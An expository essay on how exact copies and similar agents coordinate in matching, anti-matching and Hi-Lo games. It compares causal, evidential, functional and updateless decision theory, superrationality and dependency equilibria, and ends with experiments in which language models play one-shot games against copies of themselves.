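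An evidential player doesn't need a starting value for *q*. The copy says the same word as the player, so either word is worth 1 in the matching game and 0 in the anti-matching game. In Hi-Lo, going right is worth 11 and going left is worth 10, so the player goes right.

Now suppose that each player can also toss a coin and say whichever side comes up. If the copies' coins are independent, the evidential values are:

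| | Matching game | Anti-matching game |
|---|---|---|
| Say heads | 1 | 0 |
| Say tails | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An evidential player therefore says a word in the matching game and tosses the coin in the anti-matching game, which is the best that copies can do without messages or role markers. By the causal formula, the coin is worth 1/2 whatever *q* is. A causal player is indifferent if *q* is exactly 1/2, but otherwise won't toss the coin, because one of the words is worth more.

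Renaming the copy's options turns the anti-matching table into the matching table, as in Bunthut's argument. But a copy that always says the same word as the player then always says the opposite word under the new names. Either word is still worth 0 to an evidential player, and a causal player's deliberation still settles at 1/2. Both theories' advice depends on the correlation between the choices as well as on the payoff table.

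If the other player is merely similar to you, the correlation is imperfect. Suppose the other player says the same word as you with probability *r*, whichever word you say. Each word is then worth *r* in the matching game and 1 − *r* in the anti-matching game, while a coin is still worth 1/2. If *r* is above 1/2, the best choices by evidential decision theory are the same as with a perfect copy. The tie between the words can break if the probability of a match depends on which word you say. For example, if a match is 95% likely when you say heads and only 80% likely when you say tails, heads is better in the matching game.

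Lopsidedness also matters in Hi-Lo. Let *a* be the probability that the other footballer goes right if you do, and *b* the probability that they go left if you do. Right has the higher evidential value if

11*a* > 10*b*

If *a* and *b* are equal, right is better however small they are. But if *a* is 0.85 and *b* is 0.95, right is worth 9.35 and left 9.5. If your choice gives no evidence about the other footballer's, then *a* is your credence that they will go right, *b* is 1 − *a*, and the regress between separate footballers returns. Evidential decision theory therefore solves Hi-Lo only for players with suitable beliefs about how their choices are linked.

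In Hi-Lo, evidential players do better than causal players who both go left, just as they tend to leave Newcomb's problem richer. Arntzenius denies that such results show evidential players to be more rational, and gives an example in which they do worse. Mary, an evidential agent, repeatedly faces Harry's choice between betting on the Yankees and betting on the Red Sox. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose. If she is going to win, the Red Sox bet pays more, and if she is going to lose, it costs less. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents. Mary's case weakens the general argument from results, but causal footballers who both go left still do worse than evidential ones.

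### Dependency equilibria

Wolfgang Spohn developed an equilibrium concept for players who all take such correlations into account. In a *dependency equilibrium*, the players share one probability distribution over combinations of acts. Each act with positive probability must be at least as good for its player as any alternative, given what each act indicates about the other players' acts. In an earlier paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) reports that he had the idea 24 years before and set it aside as "of doubtful sense". He returned to it because it makes cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma a rational possibility.

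Both penny games have a range of dependency equilibria. Suppose that heads–heads and tails–tails each have probability *x*, and that heads–tails and tails–heads each have probability 1/2 − *x*. Whichever word you say, the other player says the same one with probability 2*x*. The two words are then equally good, so every *x* from 0 to 1/2 gives an equilibrium of both games. This equilibrium is worth 2*x* in the matching game and 1 − 2*x* in the anti-matching game.

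At *x* = 1/2 the players always say the same word, so they always lose the anti-matching game. This is still a dependency equilibrium, because neither player would expect to do better by saying the other word. Spohn and colleagues find the same kind of equilibrium in Hi-Lo when each player is certain that the other will do the opposite, and call it an "unhappy dependence". The equilibrium at *x* = 1/2 is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to say heads could infer that the other player will also say heads, and would gain by saying tails.

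Spohn and colleagues prove that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. The winning outcome heads–tails is therefore a dependency equilibrium of the anti-matching game, but copies with the same information can't coordinate on it.

Spohn and colleagues leave open how players select an equilibrium, a problem they consider even more pressing for dependency equilibria than for Nash equilibria. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, while the equations for dependency equilibria have a high-dimensional set of solutions. The paper studies equilibrium concepts between these two, in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on each other.

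Spohn argues that two simultaneous choices can depend on each other even if neither causes the other, because a correlation can come from a common cause. People's beliefs and desires cause their choices, and two people's beliefs and desires can have a shared history. For copies, the common cause is the decision procedure they share. A causal decision theorist can accept this explanation of the correlation and still deny that the correlation is a reason to act. Spohn and colleagues take no side between causal and evidential decision theory.

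### Predictors in place of copies

Philosophers have mostly studied these problems with a predictor in place of the copy. In Skyrms's example, a "nice demon" has predicted which of two acts you will do. If the prediction is right, the demon rewards you with 1 for act 1 or 2 for act 2. You are certain that the prediction is right. Skyrms compares this to a pure coordination game with the demon, and the unequal rewards make it a form of Hi-Lo.

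Suppose you start out 90% confident that you will do act 1. The causal values are 0.9 for act 1 and 0.2 for act 2, so you do act 1 if you follow causal decision theory. The evidential values are 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2, so you do act 2 if you follow evidential decision theory.

Some philosophers had hoped that the two theories would agree by the time the agent acts. Skyrms uses the nice demon to prove that no coherent process of gradual deliberation can guarantee this. The agent starts out certain that the demon's prediction is right. If the agent later gave a wrong prediction some chance, a bettor could get a bet on it from the agent for free and then sell it back at a profit. The agent must therefore remain certain that the demon is right, which keeps the evidential values at 1 and 2. But the causal values are 1 and 0 once the agent has settled on act 1, and 0 and 2 once the agent has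 settled on act 2, so they don't match the evidential values in either case.

In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus*, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier using highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the city he is in matches the prediction.

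This is the anti-matching game from the man's point of view. A copy wants the player to win, whereas Death wants to catch the man, but neither formula includes the other party's motives, only the agent's own payoffs and the probabilities of the states.

As the Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus* explains, an evidential agent expects to die in either city and chooses the more comfortable one. A causal agent's first answer depends on its initial credence about where Death will be. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a man who would normally have a 0.01% chance of suddenly leaving for Aleppo. After hearing Death's warning, he concludes that he will almost certainly die if he stays in Damascus, and flees. If he thinks further, he realises that his decision to flee means Death's book probably lists Aleppo.

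When the two losses are unequal, deliberation settles at a probability other than 1/2. In Skyrms's "mean demon" case, you lose 50 if you do act 1 and the demon predicted it, and 100 if you do act 2 and the demon predicted that. The acts are equally good when you are 2/3 confident that the demon has predicted act 1.

### Ratifiability and deliberation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of a *ratifiable* act, one that is still best on the assumption that you have decided to do it. In Skyrms's exact version, *A* is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative *B*,

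*U*(*A* | *A*) ≥ *U*(*B* | *A*)

Here *U*(*B* | *A*) is the causal value of *B*, calculated with the probabilities you would have if you learned that you were going to do *A*. Against a copy, both words are ratifiable in the matching game, because once you have decided on heads, heads is worth 1 and tails 0, and likewise for tails. In the anti-matching game these values are reversed, so neither word is ratifiable. Both sides are ratifiable in Hi-Lo. A rule to choose only ratifiable acts therefore doesn't select a word in the matching game or a side in Hi-Lo, and it rules out both words in the anti-matching game.

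William Harper proposed in 1986 that agents may also randomise. If you decide to toss a coin in the anti-matching game, you can infer that your copy is tossing one too, so both words are worth 1/2 and you have no reason to change your mind. This gives a causal player a reason to toss a coin, which the formula alone doesn't. But Paul Weirich described a version of the Damascus story in which Death finds anyone who randomises, and argued in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) that a rational choice need not be ratifiable. Skyrms adds that randomising might carry a penalty, or that the demon might predict how the coin will land. Tossing a coin also doesn't help against a copy that draws the same random numbers.

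Arntzenius wants rational agents to avoid decisions they will regret as soon as they make them. Rational agents end their deliberation in equilibrium, and a *mixed decision* is the credences they then have about what they will do. In the anti-matching game, they have a credence of 1/2 in choosing each word. Arntzenius admits that it is odd for a theory of decision to evaluate these credences and not the acts themselves.

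The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes indecision as a state that leads to one act or another by what is chance from the agent's perspective. He argues that Skyrms's model becomes implausible if someone can predict the result. A copy that resolves its indecision in the same way as the player raises the same difficulty, because both can be perfectly undecided and still be certain to say the same word.

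James Joyce reaches the equilibrium by a different argument. He holds that agents should use any free information that bears on their decision, and that deliberation keeps providing it until they reach equilibrium. Their options are then equally good, so they pick one. Armendt sees no need to require agents to continue to equilibrium. He holds that they should do whatever is best according to their beliefs when deliberation ends, even if it ends early, so a player who stops at *q* = 0.6 in the anti-matching game should say tails. Armendt thinks that all three accounts can still support the same practical advice for unstable problems, which is to "just pick".

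### Picking and choosing

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, selecting an option for a reason, from *picking*, selecting one when you have no reason to prefer it to the others. Someone buying a can of soup from a shelf of identical cans picks one. Evidential players have to pick a word in the matching game, and causal players have to pick one if they reach *q* = 1/2.

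Unlike a shopper choosing a can, copies can do better or worse depending on how they pick a word. The evidential value of 1 for each word in the matching game is calculated on the assumption that the copy will pick the same one. If each copy follows its own random impulse, saying heads is no evidence about the other's word, and each word is worth only 1/2. Copies therefore do better with a fixed tiebreaker, such as alphabetical order, in the matching game, and with random impulses in the anti-matching game. Armendt holds that using a tiebreaker is as good as randomising, which is correct by the causal values but not by the results against a copy.

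A player could treat the ways of picking as further options. In the matching game, "say the first word alphabetically" is better than tossing a coin, but "say the last word alphabetically" is just as good, so the player then has to pick a way of picking. Copies can stop at any point in this regress because they will both stop at the same point.

Knowing how you break ties can also remove the tie. Suppose *q* is 1/2 and a causal player realises that they always break ties alphabetically. They can then infer that they and the copy will both say heads. In the matching game, this gives them a reason to say heads, so they are now choosing rather than picking. In the anti-matching game, it gives them a reason to say tails, which contradicts the prediction that they will say heads.

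Skyrms draws a similar conclusion about the mean demon. You can't know both that you will maximise expected utility and how you will break ties, because no act is ratifiable. If you don't know how you will break ties, you can consistently know that you will maximise expected utility, but only if your credences make the two acts equally good. A causal player in the anti-matching game can therefore be certain of following causal decision theory only if they don't know which word they will say.

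## Superrationality, functional and updateless decision theory

Players who follow causal or evidential decision theory each evaluate their own acts. Hofstadter suggested that players in a symmetric game should instead ask which answer would be best if everyone gave it. Two later theories, functional and updateless decision theory, apply a similar question to an agent's decision procedure.

### Hofstadter's letter

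In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reprints a June 1983 column about a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each friend had to answer "cooperate" or "defect", and the answer counted as their move in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

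Hofstadter compares the problem to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone determines the right answer to his letter, everyone who reasons correctly will also give the same answer. Then either all twenty players cooperate and get $57 each, or all twenty defect and get $19 each, so cooperating is better. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating doesn't change the others' answers, but should change their own belief about what those answers are.

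For this to work, the players must be rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on that, and so on. Hofstadter calls reasoners who rely on each other in this way *superrational*.

### The Platonia dilemma

Players who all give the same answer win nothing in Hofstadter's *Platonia dilemma*. An eccentric trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion dollars to anyone who replies by telegram within 48 hours, provided nobody else does. The players can't contact each other or share the prize. A superrational player sees that nobody wins if all twenty reply or if none do.

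Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a die and reply with some probability *p*. If the rolls are independent,

P(exactly one reply) = 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹

The derivative of this expression is 20(1 − *p*)¹⁸(1 − 20*p*), which is zero at *p* = 1/20. The probability that exactly one person replies is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 0.38, and each player's own chance of the billion is just under 2%. With *N* players the best probability of replying is 1/*N*, and as *N* grows the success rate falls towards 1/*e*, or about 0.37. With two players the success rate is 1/2, as in the anti-matching game.

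Unlike players in the anti-matching game, each of the twenty wants to be the one who replies. If your die tells you not to reply, obeying it leaves you with no chance of winning, while replying anyway gives you a 38% chance if the other nineteen obey their dice. Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to follow the die. A player who doubts their willpower can imagine a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result.

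Hofstadter is in effect telling the players to choose a rule that covers every possible roll. With a twenty-sided die, the rule "reply only on a 20" produces a winner 38% of the time. The figure falls to 27% if everyone who rolls a 7 also replies, and to zero if everyone replies whatever they roll.

### Formal models of superrationality

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, define an action as superrationally justifiable if no other action, when chosen by everyone, would give any player more. The definition compares only outcomes on the diagonal of the payoff table, where all players do the same thing. They prove that every symmetric game has such an action and a mixed strategy with the corresponding property.

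The anti-matching game shows why the definition needs mixed strategies. If players can use only pure strategies, "both say heads" and "both say tails" are superrational outcomes, because each yields 0 and no outcome on the diagonal is better. Once mixed strategies are allowed, the only superrational strategy is to say each word with probability 1/2.

Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, give a formula for any symmetric two-player game with two options. Both players get *R* if they both choose option 1 and *P* if they both choose option 2. If they differ, the one who chose option 1 gets *S* and the other gets *T*. When both choose option 1 with probability *p*, each can expect

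*W*(*p*) = *p*²(*R* + *P* − *T* − *S*) + *p*(*T* + *S* − 2*P*) + *P*

In a *co-action equilibrium*, both players use the *p* that maximizes *W*. In the penny games, *W* is the copies' chance of winning, so the best *p* is 1/2 in the anti-matching game, while 0 and 1 are tied for best in the matching game. The matching game therefore has two co-action equilibria, which contradicts Sasidevan and Sinha's claim that the equilibrium is always unique.

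Hofstadter's argument has the same gap. It assumes that players who reason correctly will all reach one answer, but there is no reason to choose heads over tails. Copies break ties the same way, but superrational players who are not copies know only that they reason equally well, not how the others break ties.

Sasidevan and Sinha contrast their players, who share a strategy but may act differently, with Hofstadter's, who they say always act alike. Hofstadter had already allowed for such players, however, with the dice in the Platonia dilemma. Still, the formula shows that superrational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have a reason to break the symmetry as well as to cooperate when the temptation *T* is large enough. Suppose that *R* is 3, *P* is 1, *S* is 0 and *T* is 10. Two players who both cooperate get 3 each, while a cooperator and a defector get an average of 5. The best common strategy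 is to cooperate with probability 2/3, which gives each player an expected payoff of about 3.67.

The definitions also assume that players know which of their options count as the same. Tohmé and Viglizzo find no superrational solution to Battle of the Sexes, because the players disagree about which common choice is best. But if the options are described as "my favourite" and "your favourite", the game becomes symmetric, and the superrational solution is to choose each with equal probability. The result depends on how one pairs the players' options, as does Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's advice to interchangeable players.

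### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, replace the assumption of equal rationality with the claim that an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function, which other systems may also compute. For example, two working calculators show the same answer to the same sum, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems *subjunctively depend* on the function they both compute.

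*Functional decision theory* tells agents to ask which output of their decision function would have the best results, taking into account everything that depends on that output. As a formula,

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, *x* is what the agent has observed and *V* is the value of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the *a* with the highest expected value. The "do" operation sets the function's output to *a* and updates only what depends on it. Causal decision theory can use the same operation, but applies it to the agent's physical act, so the copy's act does not change.

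*Updateless decision theory* is Wei Dai's invention. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent following it judges its options by the beliefs it held before observing anything. In the first version, *UDT1*, an agent that runs a program *S* and observes *x* chooses the *a* that maximises

E[*U* | *S*(*x*) = *a*]

where *U* is the agent's utility and *S*(*x*) is the program's output when it observes *x*. Wei Dai prefers ordinary conditional probabilities to interventions on a graph, which makes UDT closer to evidential decision theory in this respect.

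In the penny games, two copies with the same information run the same function on the same input. Each option therefore has the same value under functional and updateless decision theory as under evidential decision theory, so the copies say a word in the matching game and toss a coin in the anti-matching game.

Functional and evidential players can still choose differently in Hi-Lo. An evidential footballer who is certain of going left can't calculate the value of going right, because that would mean conditioning on an event with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent with suitably extreme beliefs can end up doing anything. A functional footballer can still suppose that the function returns "right", see that both copies would then go right, and prefer that outcome.

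Functional decision theory requires agents to reason about impossibilities. If an agent's decision function returns "right", it could not have returned "left", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equalled anything but 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to reason about such cases. Their formula takes the graph *G* as given, and they say working out how to construct it is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

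Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of the anti-matching game in a footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while causal and evidential agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing her result with that of a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. The comparison makes sense for the penny games, where each player faces their own copy and no deterministic agent can win. But they admit that they don't know how, in general, to turn a game that is unfair to one theory into a corresponding game for another.

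### Wei Dai's game

Wei Dai found a flaw in UDT1, his own theory. In his example, someone has just copied you, numbered the copies 1 and 2, and told each its own number. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

This is the anti-matching game with role markers, so it should be easy. But a UDT1 agent who sees the number 1 has to work out what *S*(1) = A would imply about *S*(2), the output of the same program on a different input. Wei Dai considers two answers:

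- Saying A implies that copy 2 also says A. By symmetry, saying B implies that copy 2 says B, so both options are worth nothing.
- Saying A implies that copy 2 says B. By symmetry, saying B implies that copy 2 says A. Either option is then worth $10, and the agent can just pick A. But copy 2 finds the same tie, breaks it in the same way and also chooses A.

One could question the appeal to symmetry, since 1 and 2 are different inputs. A UDT1 agent would win if it were certain from the start that copy 1 says A and copy 2 says B, or the reverse, because each copy would then see that playing its part wins. But UDT1 doesn't supply either belief. An agent certain that both copies say A would have each copy switch to B, and both would lose. Evaluating each action separately brings back the footballers' problem, even though the two players are copies.

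Wei Dai's remedy, *UDT1.1*, is to choose a whole *policy*, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every observation. The agent sets its number aside, finds the policy π that maximises

E[*U* | *S* = π]

and only then looks up what π prescribes for the number it saw. There are four policies:

| If you see 1 | If you see 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
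| B | A | $10 |

The last two are equally good. Both copies evaluate the same list and break the tie in the same way. If they take the earlier of the two, copy 1 says A, copy 2 says B and they win.

UDT1 can also fail when an agent's choices in different situations need to match. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the result to an agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. This is a Hi-Lo game between the agent and its counterfactual self. A UDT1 agent may take the $10 if its prior beliefs lead it to expect its counterfactual self to take the $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares policies and always takes the $20.

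### The remaining tie

Role markers and policies turn the anti-matching game into a matching game in which the options are "1 says A, 2 says B" and "1 says B, 2 says A". Copies can win it by breaking the tie in the same way, but agents with different programs may break it differently. Suppose two such agents have the labels "club" and "spade", and each assigns A to the label it ranks first. Clubs come first in the alphabet, but spades outrank clubs in bridge. If the club agent uses alphabetical order and the spade agent uses bridge order, both say A and lose.

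*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a post on the same forum, replies that every decision theory needs some way to break ties, so ties don't explain why UDT1 fails. Suppose both copies slightly prefer "1 says A, 2 says B" to the reverse. The policies are no longer tied, but the UDT1 agent still can't tell what its own answer implies about the other copy's.

The post describes these agents as looking for proofs. A UDT1 agent tries to prove statements of the form "if all my instances that observe *x* do *a*, I will get *u*". A UDT1.1 agent tries to prove similar statements about policies. In one game, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob, who are in separate rooms, which of two buttons to press, and may give them different instructions. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys and nothing if neither does. A UDT1 agent finds no useful proof in this game. Alice can't prove that everyone who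 is told to press button 1 gets $500 by complying, because Bob may have been told to press button 2.

This game has only one equilibrium, so the difficulty isn't a tie or a choice between equilibria. A causal player would also simply obey, since obeying is better whatever the other person does. In the discussion, another participant objected that an agent using probabilities instead of proofs would obey unless it thought that its own obedience made the other's less likely. That seems right here, but it doesn't help in Wei Dai's game, where the better answer depends on what the copy does.

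The reply therefore explains correctly that UDT1 fails because the copies see different things. But the remaining tie can still cause failure, because UDT1.1 guarantees success only between agents that break ties the same way.

### Whether functional decision theory dropped policies

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* also objects that functional decision theory "mystifyingly dropped" the choice of policies and went back to UDT1. The formula above does choose one action for the observation *x*. In Wei Dai's game, copy 1 would set the function's output for the input "1", and the graph would then have to show how this affects the output for the input "2", which leads to the same dead end.

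But Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version that chooses policies instead of actions. The paper uses actions for simplicity, because as far as they can tell the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. The complaint therefore applies to the published formula but not to the theory they hold. The difference doesn't show up in their own examples with several agents, because the agents all see the same thing. In one, ten people each decide whether to pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1 million if all ten do. Agents who follow functional decision theory and know that they reason alike all vote.

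### Slightly different views of the payoffs

So far, different observations have mattered because they gave the copies different roles. Different observations can also prevent agreement, even when the players see almost the same thing. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* takes its title from the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. It describes a game in which two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets *u*, a value between 0 and 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

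The players can agree on policies in advance, but they never learn *u* exactly. Each gets a separate reading, drawn at random between *u* − ε and *u* + ε, where ε is small. Suppose they adopt the obvious policy of choosing Y if their reading is above 1 and X otherwise. If *u* is exactly 1, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so the players match only half the time.

The post proves that no plan avoids this problem if the players choose independently given their readings. Whatever their policies, there is some *u* at which they can expect no more than

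max(1, *u*) − 1/2

where max(1, *u*) is what they would get by always matching on the better option. To see why, let *t*(*u*) be the probability that player 1 chooses Y when the true payoff is *u*. A small change in *u* only slightly changes the distribution of player 1's readings, so *t* has no jumps. There are three cases:

- If *t*(0) is at least 1/2, player 1 chooses Y at least half the time when Y is worthless. The players can then expect at most 1/2, when they could have had 1.
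- If *t*(2) is at most 1/2, player 1 chooses X at least half the time when matching on Y pays 2. They can then expect at most 1.5.
- Otherwise *t* rises from below 1/2 to above it, so it equals 1/2 at some *u* in between. There the players match exactly half the time, whatever player 2 does. They get at most half of max(1, *u*), which is at least 1/2 short of the best.

The players can do much better if, after taking their readings, both see the same random number *R*, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The post gives policies that guarantee an expected payoff of at least

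max(1, *u*) − 2√ε − ε

for every *u*. They amount to drawing a shared random cutoff between 1 − √ε and 1 + √ε, and choosing Y if your reading is above it. The players differ only if the cutoff falls between their two readings. The readings are at most 2ε apart and the cutoff can fall anywhere in a range of width 2√ε, so this happens with probability at most √ε.

If *u* is more than √ε + ε away from 1, both readings are on the same side of every possible cutoff, and the players always match on the better option. If *u* is closer to 1 than that, they match with probability at least 1 − √ε, and choosing the worse option lowers their payoff by at most √ε + ε. (The post does not account for matches on Y yielding slightly less than 1 in this range, but its bound still holds.) If ε is 0.0001, the players lose at most about 0.02. When ε is below about 0.05, the guarantee is better than anything independent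 players can achieve. An appendix extends the method to any common-payoff game with finitely many options.

A commenter objected that shared randomness helps only against an adversary who knows the players' plan and chooses *u* to defeat it. Players with definite beliefs about *u* could agree on a fixed cutoff that *u* is unlikely to be near. The post itself acknowledges that such players don't need randomness, but adds that accurate beliefs can be hard to come by and the guarantee holds without them. The theorem is therefore about what players can ensure in the worst case. Copies face this problem too. They are sure to match when they have the same information, but each copy's reading is an input to its program, and slightly different readings can lead to different outputs. Shared randomness protects them here, although it ruins identical copies' chances in the anti-matching game.

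### Agents that are alike but not copies

Hofstadter's friends were not copies of each other, and they mostly rejected his argument. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for reasons other than his argument. One didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, did treat his own mind as evidence about the others. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected, because defecting paid more however many cooperated. His prediction was accurate, but he used only his reasoning before the final decision to predict the others, and assumed that the decision itself was independent of theirs. Hofstadter thinks the similarity in the players' reasoning extends to the final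 decision.

Small doubts about that likeness can undermine cooperation. In *Wolf's dilemma*, devised by one of Hofstadter's friends, twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Copies would all refrain. If the nineteen others choose independently, however, refraining is better only if each of them refrains with a probability above about 89%. Hofstadter describes a "reverberant doubt" in which you suspect that one person might waver, notice that you are now wavering too, infer that everyone is, and push. Quick reasoners may reach this conclusion sooner.

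Yudkowsky and Soares say that imperfect prediction or chance weakens the dependence between two agents without removing it. Suppose the other player runs your procedure with probability *s* and otherwise says either word with equal probability. You then both say the same word with probability (1 + *s*)/2. This is above 1/2 for any *s* above zero, so a functional player, like an evidential one, should choose as if facing a copy.

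It is harder to say what *s* is for two people. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude correlations that don't run through the decision function. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. But suppose two people both lean towards "heads" because they grew up hearing "heads or tails". That leaning might be part of a procedure they share or an influence on two separate procedures. Evidential players can count the correlation in either case, but functional players have to decide which case they are in, and the theory doesn't yet include a way to do so.

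Formal models of superrationality assume that certain players are alike. Sasidevan and Sinha suggest dividing the players of a non-symmetric game into clusters whose members are in the same position, and treating each cluster as one player whose members choose the same strategy. Tohmé and Viglizzo represent players' beliefs as *types*, and use an equivalence relation to link types that come from different sets. Both approaches specify what players should do once they count as alike, but not how a player could tell whether they are.

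### Comparison with team reasoning

A team reasoner asks what "we" should do, and a functional agent asks what its procedure should output. For two copies in Hi-Lo, the answer to both questions is "right". Critics have noticed the similarity. According to Sasidevan and Sinha, the game theorist Ken Binmore objects that arguments like Hofstadter's are limited to outcomes on the diagonal and so turn the game into a collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players can reach every cell of the table, since players who randomize may act differently. That is true, but the players still choose one *p* on behalf of both, which is what Binmore objects to.

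The theories nonetheless rest on different premises. Team reasoners need a common objective and assurance that the others also identify with the team, but they needn't think alike in other respects. Functional agents need to share a procedure but not a goal. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, a functional agent cooperates only to make more money for herself. Team reasoners also consider combinations of actions from the start, so "player 1 says heads, player 2 says tails" is an obvious plan if the players have role markers. Updateless decision theory considered such combinations only after UDT1 was revised to UDT1.1.

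The two approaches may overlap when strangers have to coordinate. If two footballers who have never met both work out which joint plan is best, they are like calculators of different designs doing the same sum, and an agent following functional decision theory could treat their answers as depending on each other. But when two plans are equally good, the sum has no single answer, and neither theory determines which plan strangers should follow.

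*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* proposes a rule very close to team reasoning, on which players who all have the same utility function should follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected utility, and stick to it whatever they observe. Nobody can gain by departing from this plan alone, because no alternative is better for anyone. The rule doesn't require proofs about other people's minds, and choosing the simplest equilibrium is meant to break ties. It still needs to be restricted to policies the players can follow, since players who don't know which player they are can't follow "one says heads, the other tails".

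The post first presents this as something a player can do unilaterally. A commenter pointed out that this may not be best if the others have settled on something else, and suggested that a player is at most justified in *assuming* that they follow the rule. The author agreed that this sounded right but remained unsure about the whole idea. This is the same dispute as the one between A and the coach, because a footballer whose teammate is going left does worse by going right.

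### Whether game theory reduces to decision theory

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* holds that decision theory can handle games in which everyone wants the same thing, but that game theory as a whole will never reduce to it. Its rule is meant to mark this boundary. The Prisoner's Dilemma falls outside it because the players value the same outcomes differently, so they need a theory of bargaining.

Another participant gave two reasons to hope for a reduction. One involves *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that let agents reason about each other the way they reason about everything else. Agents that have such an oracle and maximise expected utility play Nash equilibria. The other is an argument by Aumann that correlated equilibria follow from each player's individual rationality. The post's author answered that agents could achieve more than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma only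 if the oracle had a "will of its own" that pulled them towards better outcomes, which would impose the solution from above. The author expected further work to yield "a zoo of solutions" and no single best one.

The conflict of interest doesn't matter for the penny games, but each game has several Nash equilibria, so players who could prove that rational agents play one of them still wouldn't know which. The participant who defended the reduction also mentioned *cooperative oracles*, which would lead agents to equilibria that are close to the best available. That would be enough for Hi-Lo, but not for the matching game, where heads–heads and tails–tails are equally good.

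## Experiments with programs that play copies of themselves

Philosophers have to imagine exact copies, but anyone can run several instances of one large language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues. For each next word or part of a word, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. Two instances with the same prompt start from the same probabilities but draw independently, much like the copies who share a probability *p* but toss their own coins.

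A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable word, so two instances with the same prompt should behave like deterministic copies. But Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the answers of most leading models still vary at temperature 0.

Differences between the instances' prompts can matter more than randomness. An instance that reads "you are player 1" has a role marker, and one that sees the options in another order has a different frame. What an experiment shows about copies therefore depends on exactly what each instance read.

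### Thirteen models in one-shot games

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen language models play games against themselves. Two instances of a model each saw a payoff table, learned that the other player was running the same model, and gave a probability for each option. They played once and could not communicate. The seven scored games included a matching game, an anti-matching game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, most of them in versions with two to ten options. The researchers rotated the option labels to control for models that favour whatever comes first.

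The score compares the players' total payoff *a* with three benchmarks:

*s* = (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*

*s* = (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) if *a* is below *N*

Here *O* and *W* are the best and worst totals in the table, and *N* is the total at the worst symmetric equilibrium. So "beating Nash" means beating that equilibrium, not every Nash equilibrium. For example, two players who both say heads in the matching game score 1, even though heads–heads is a Nash equilibrium.

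In both penny games, *N* is what the players get by mixing evenly, so players who win a fraction *w* of the time score 2*w* − 1. For copies that both say heads with probability *p*, this gives

matching game: *s* = (2*p* − 1)²

anti-matching game: *s* = −(2*p* − 1)²

Such copies can't score below 0 in the first game or above 0 in the second.

Eleven of the models were small and free for anyone to download, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Several did well when the players had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. In the two-option game, a score of −0.5 means that the players differed only a quarter of the time, whereas they would have differed half the time by tossing coins. Larger models in this group were not consistently better than smaller ones.

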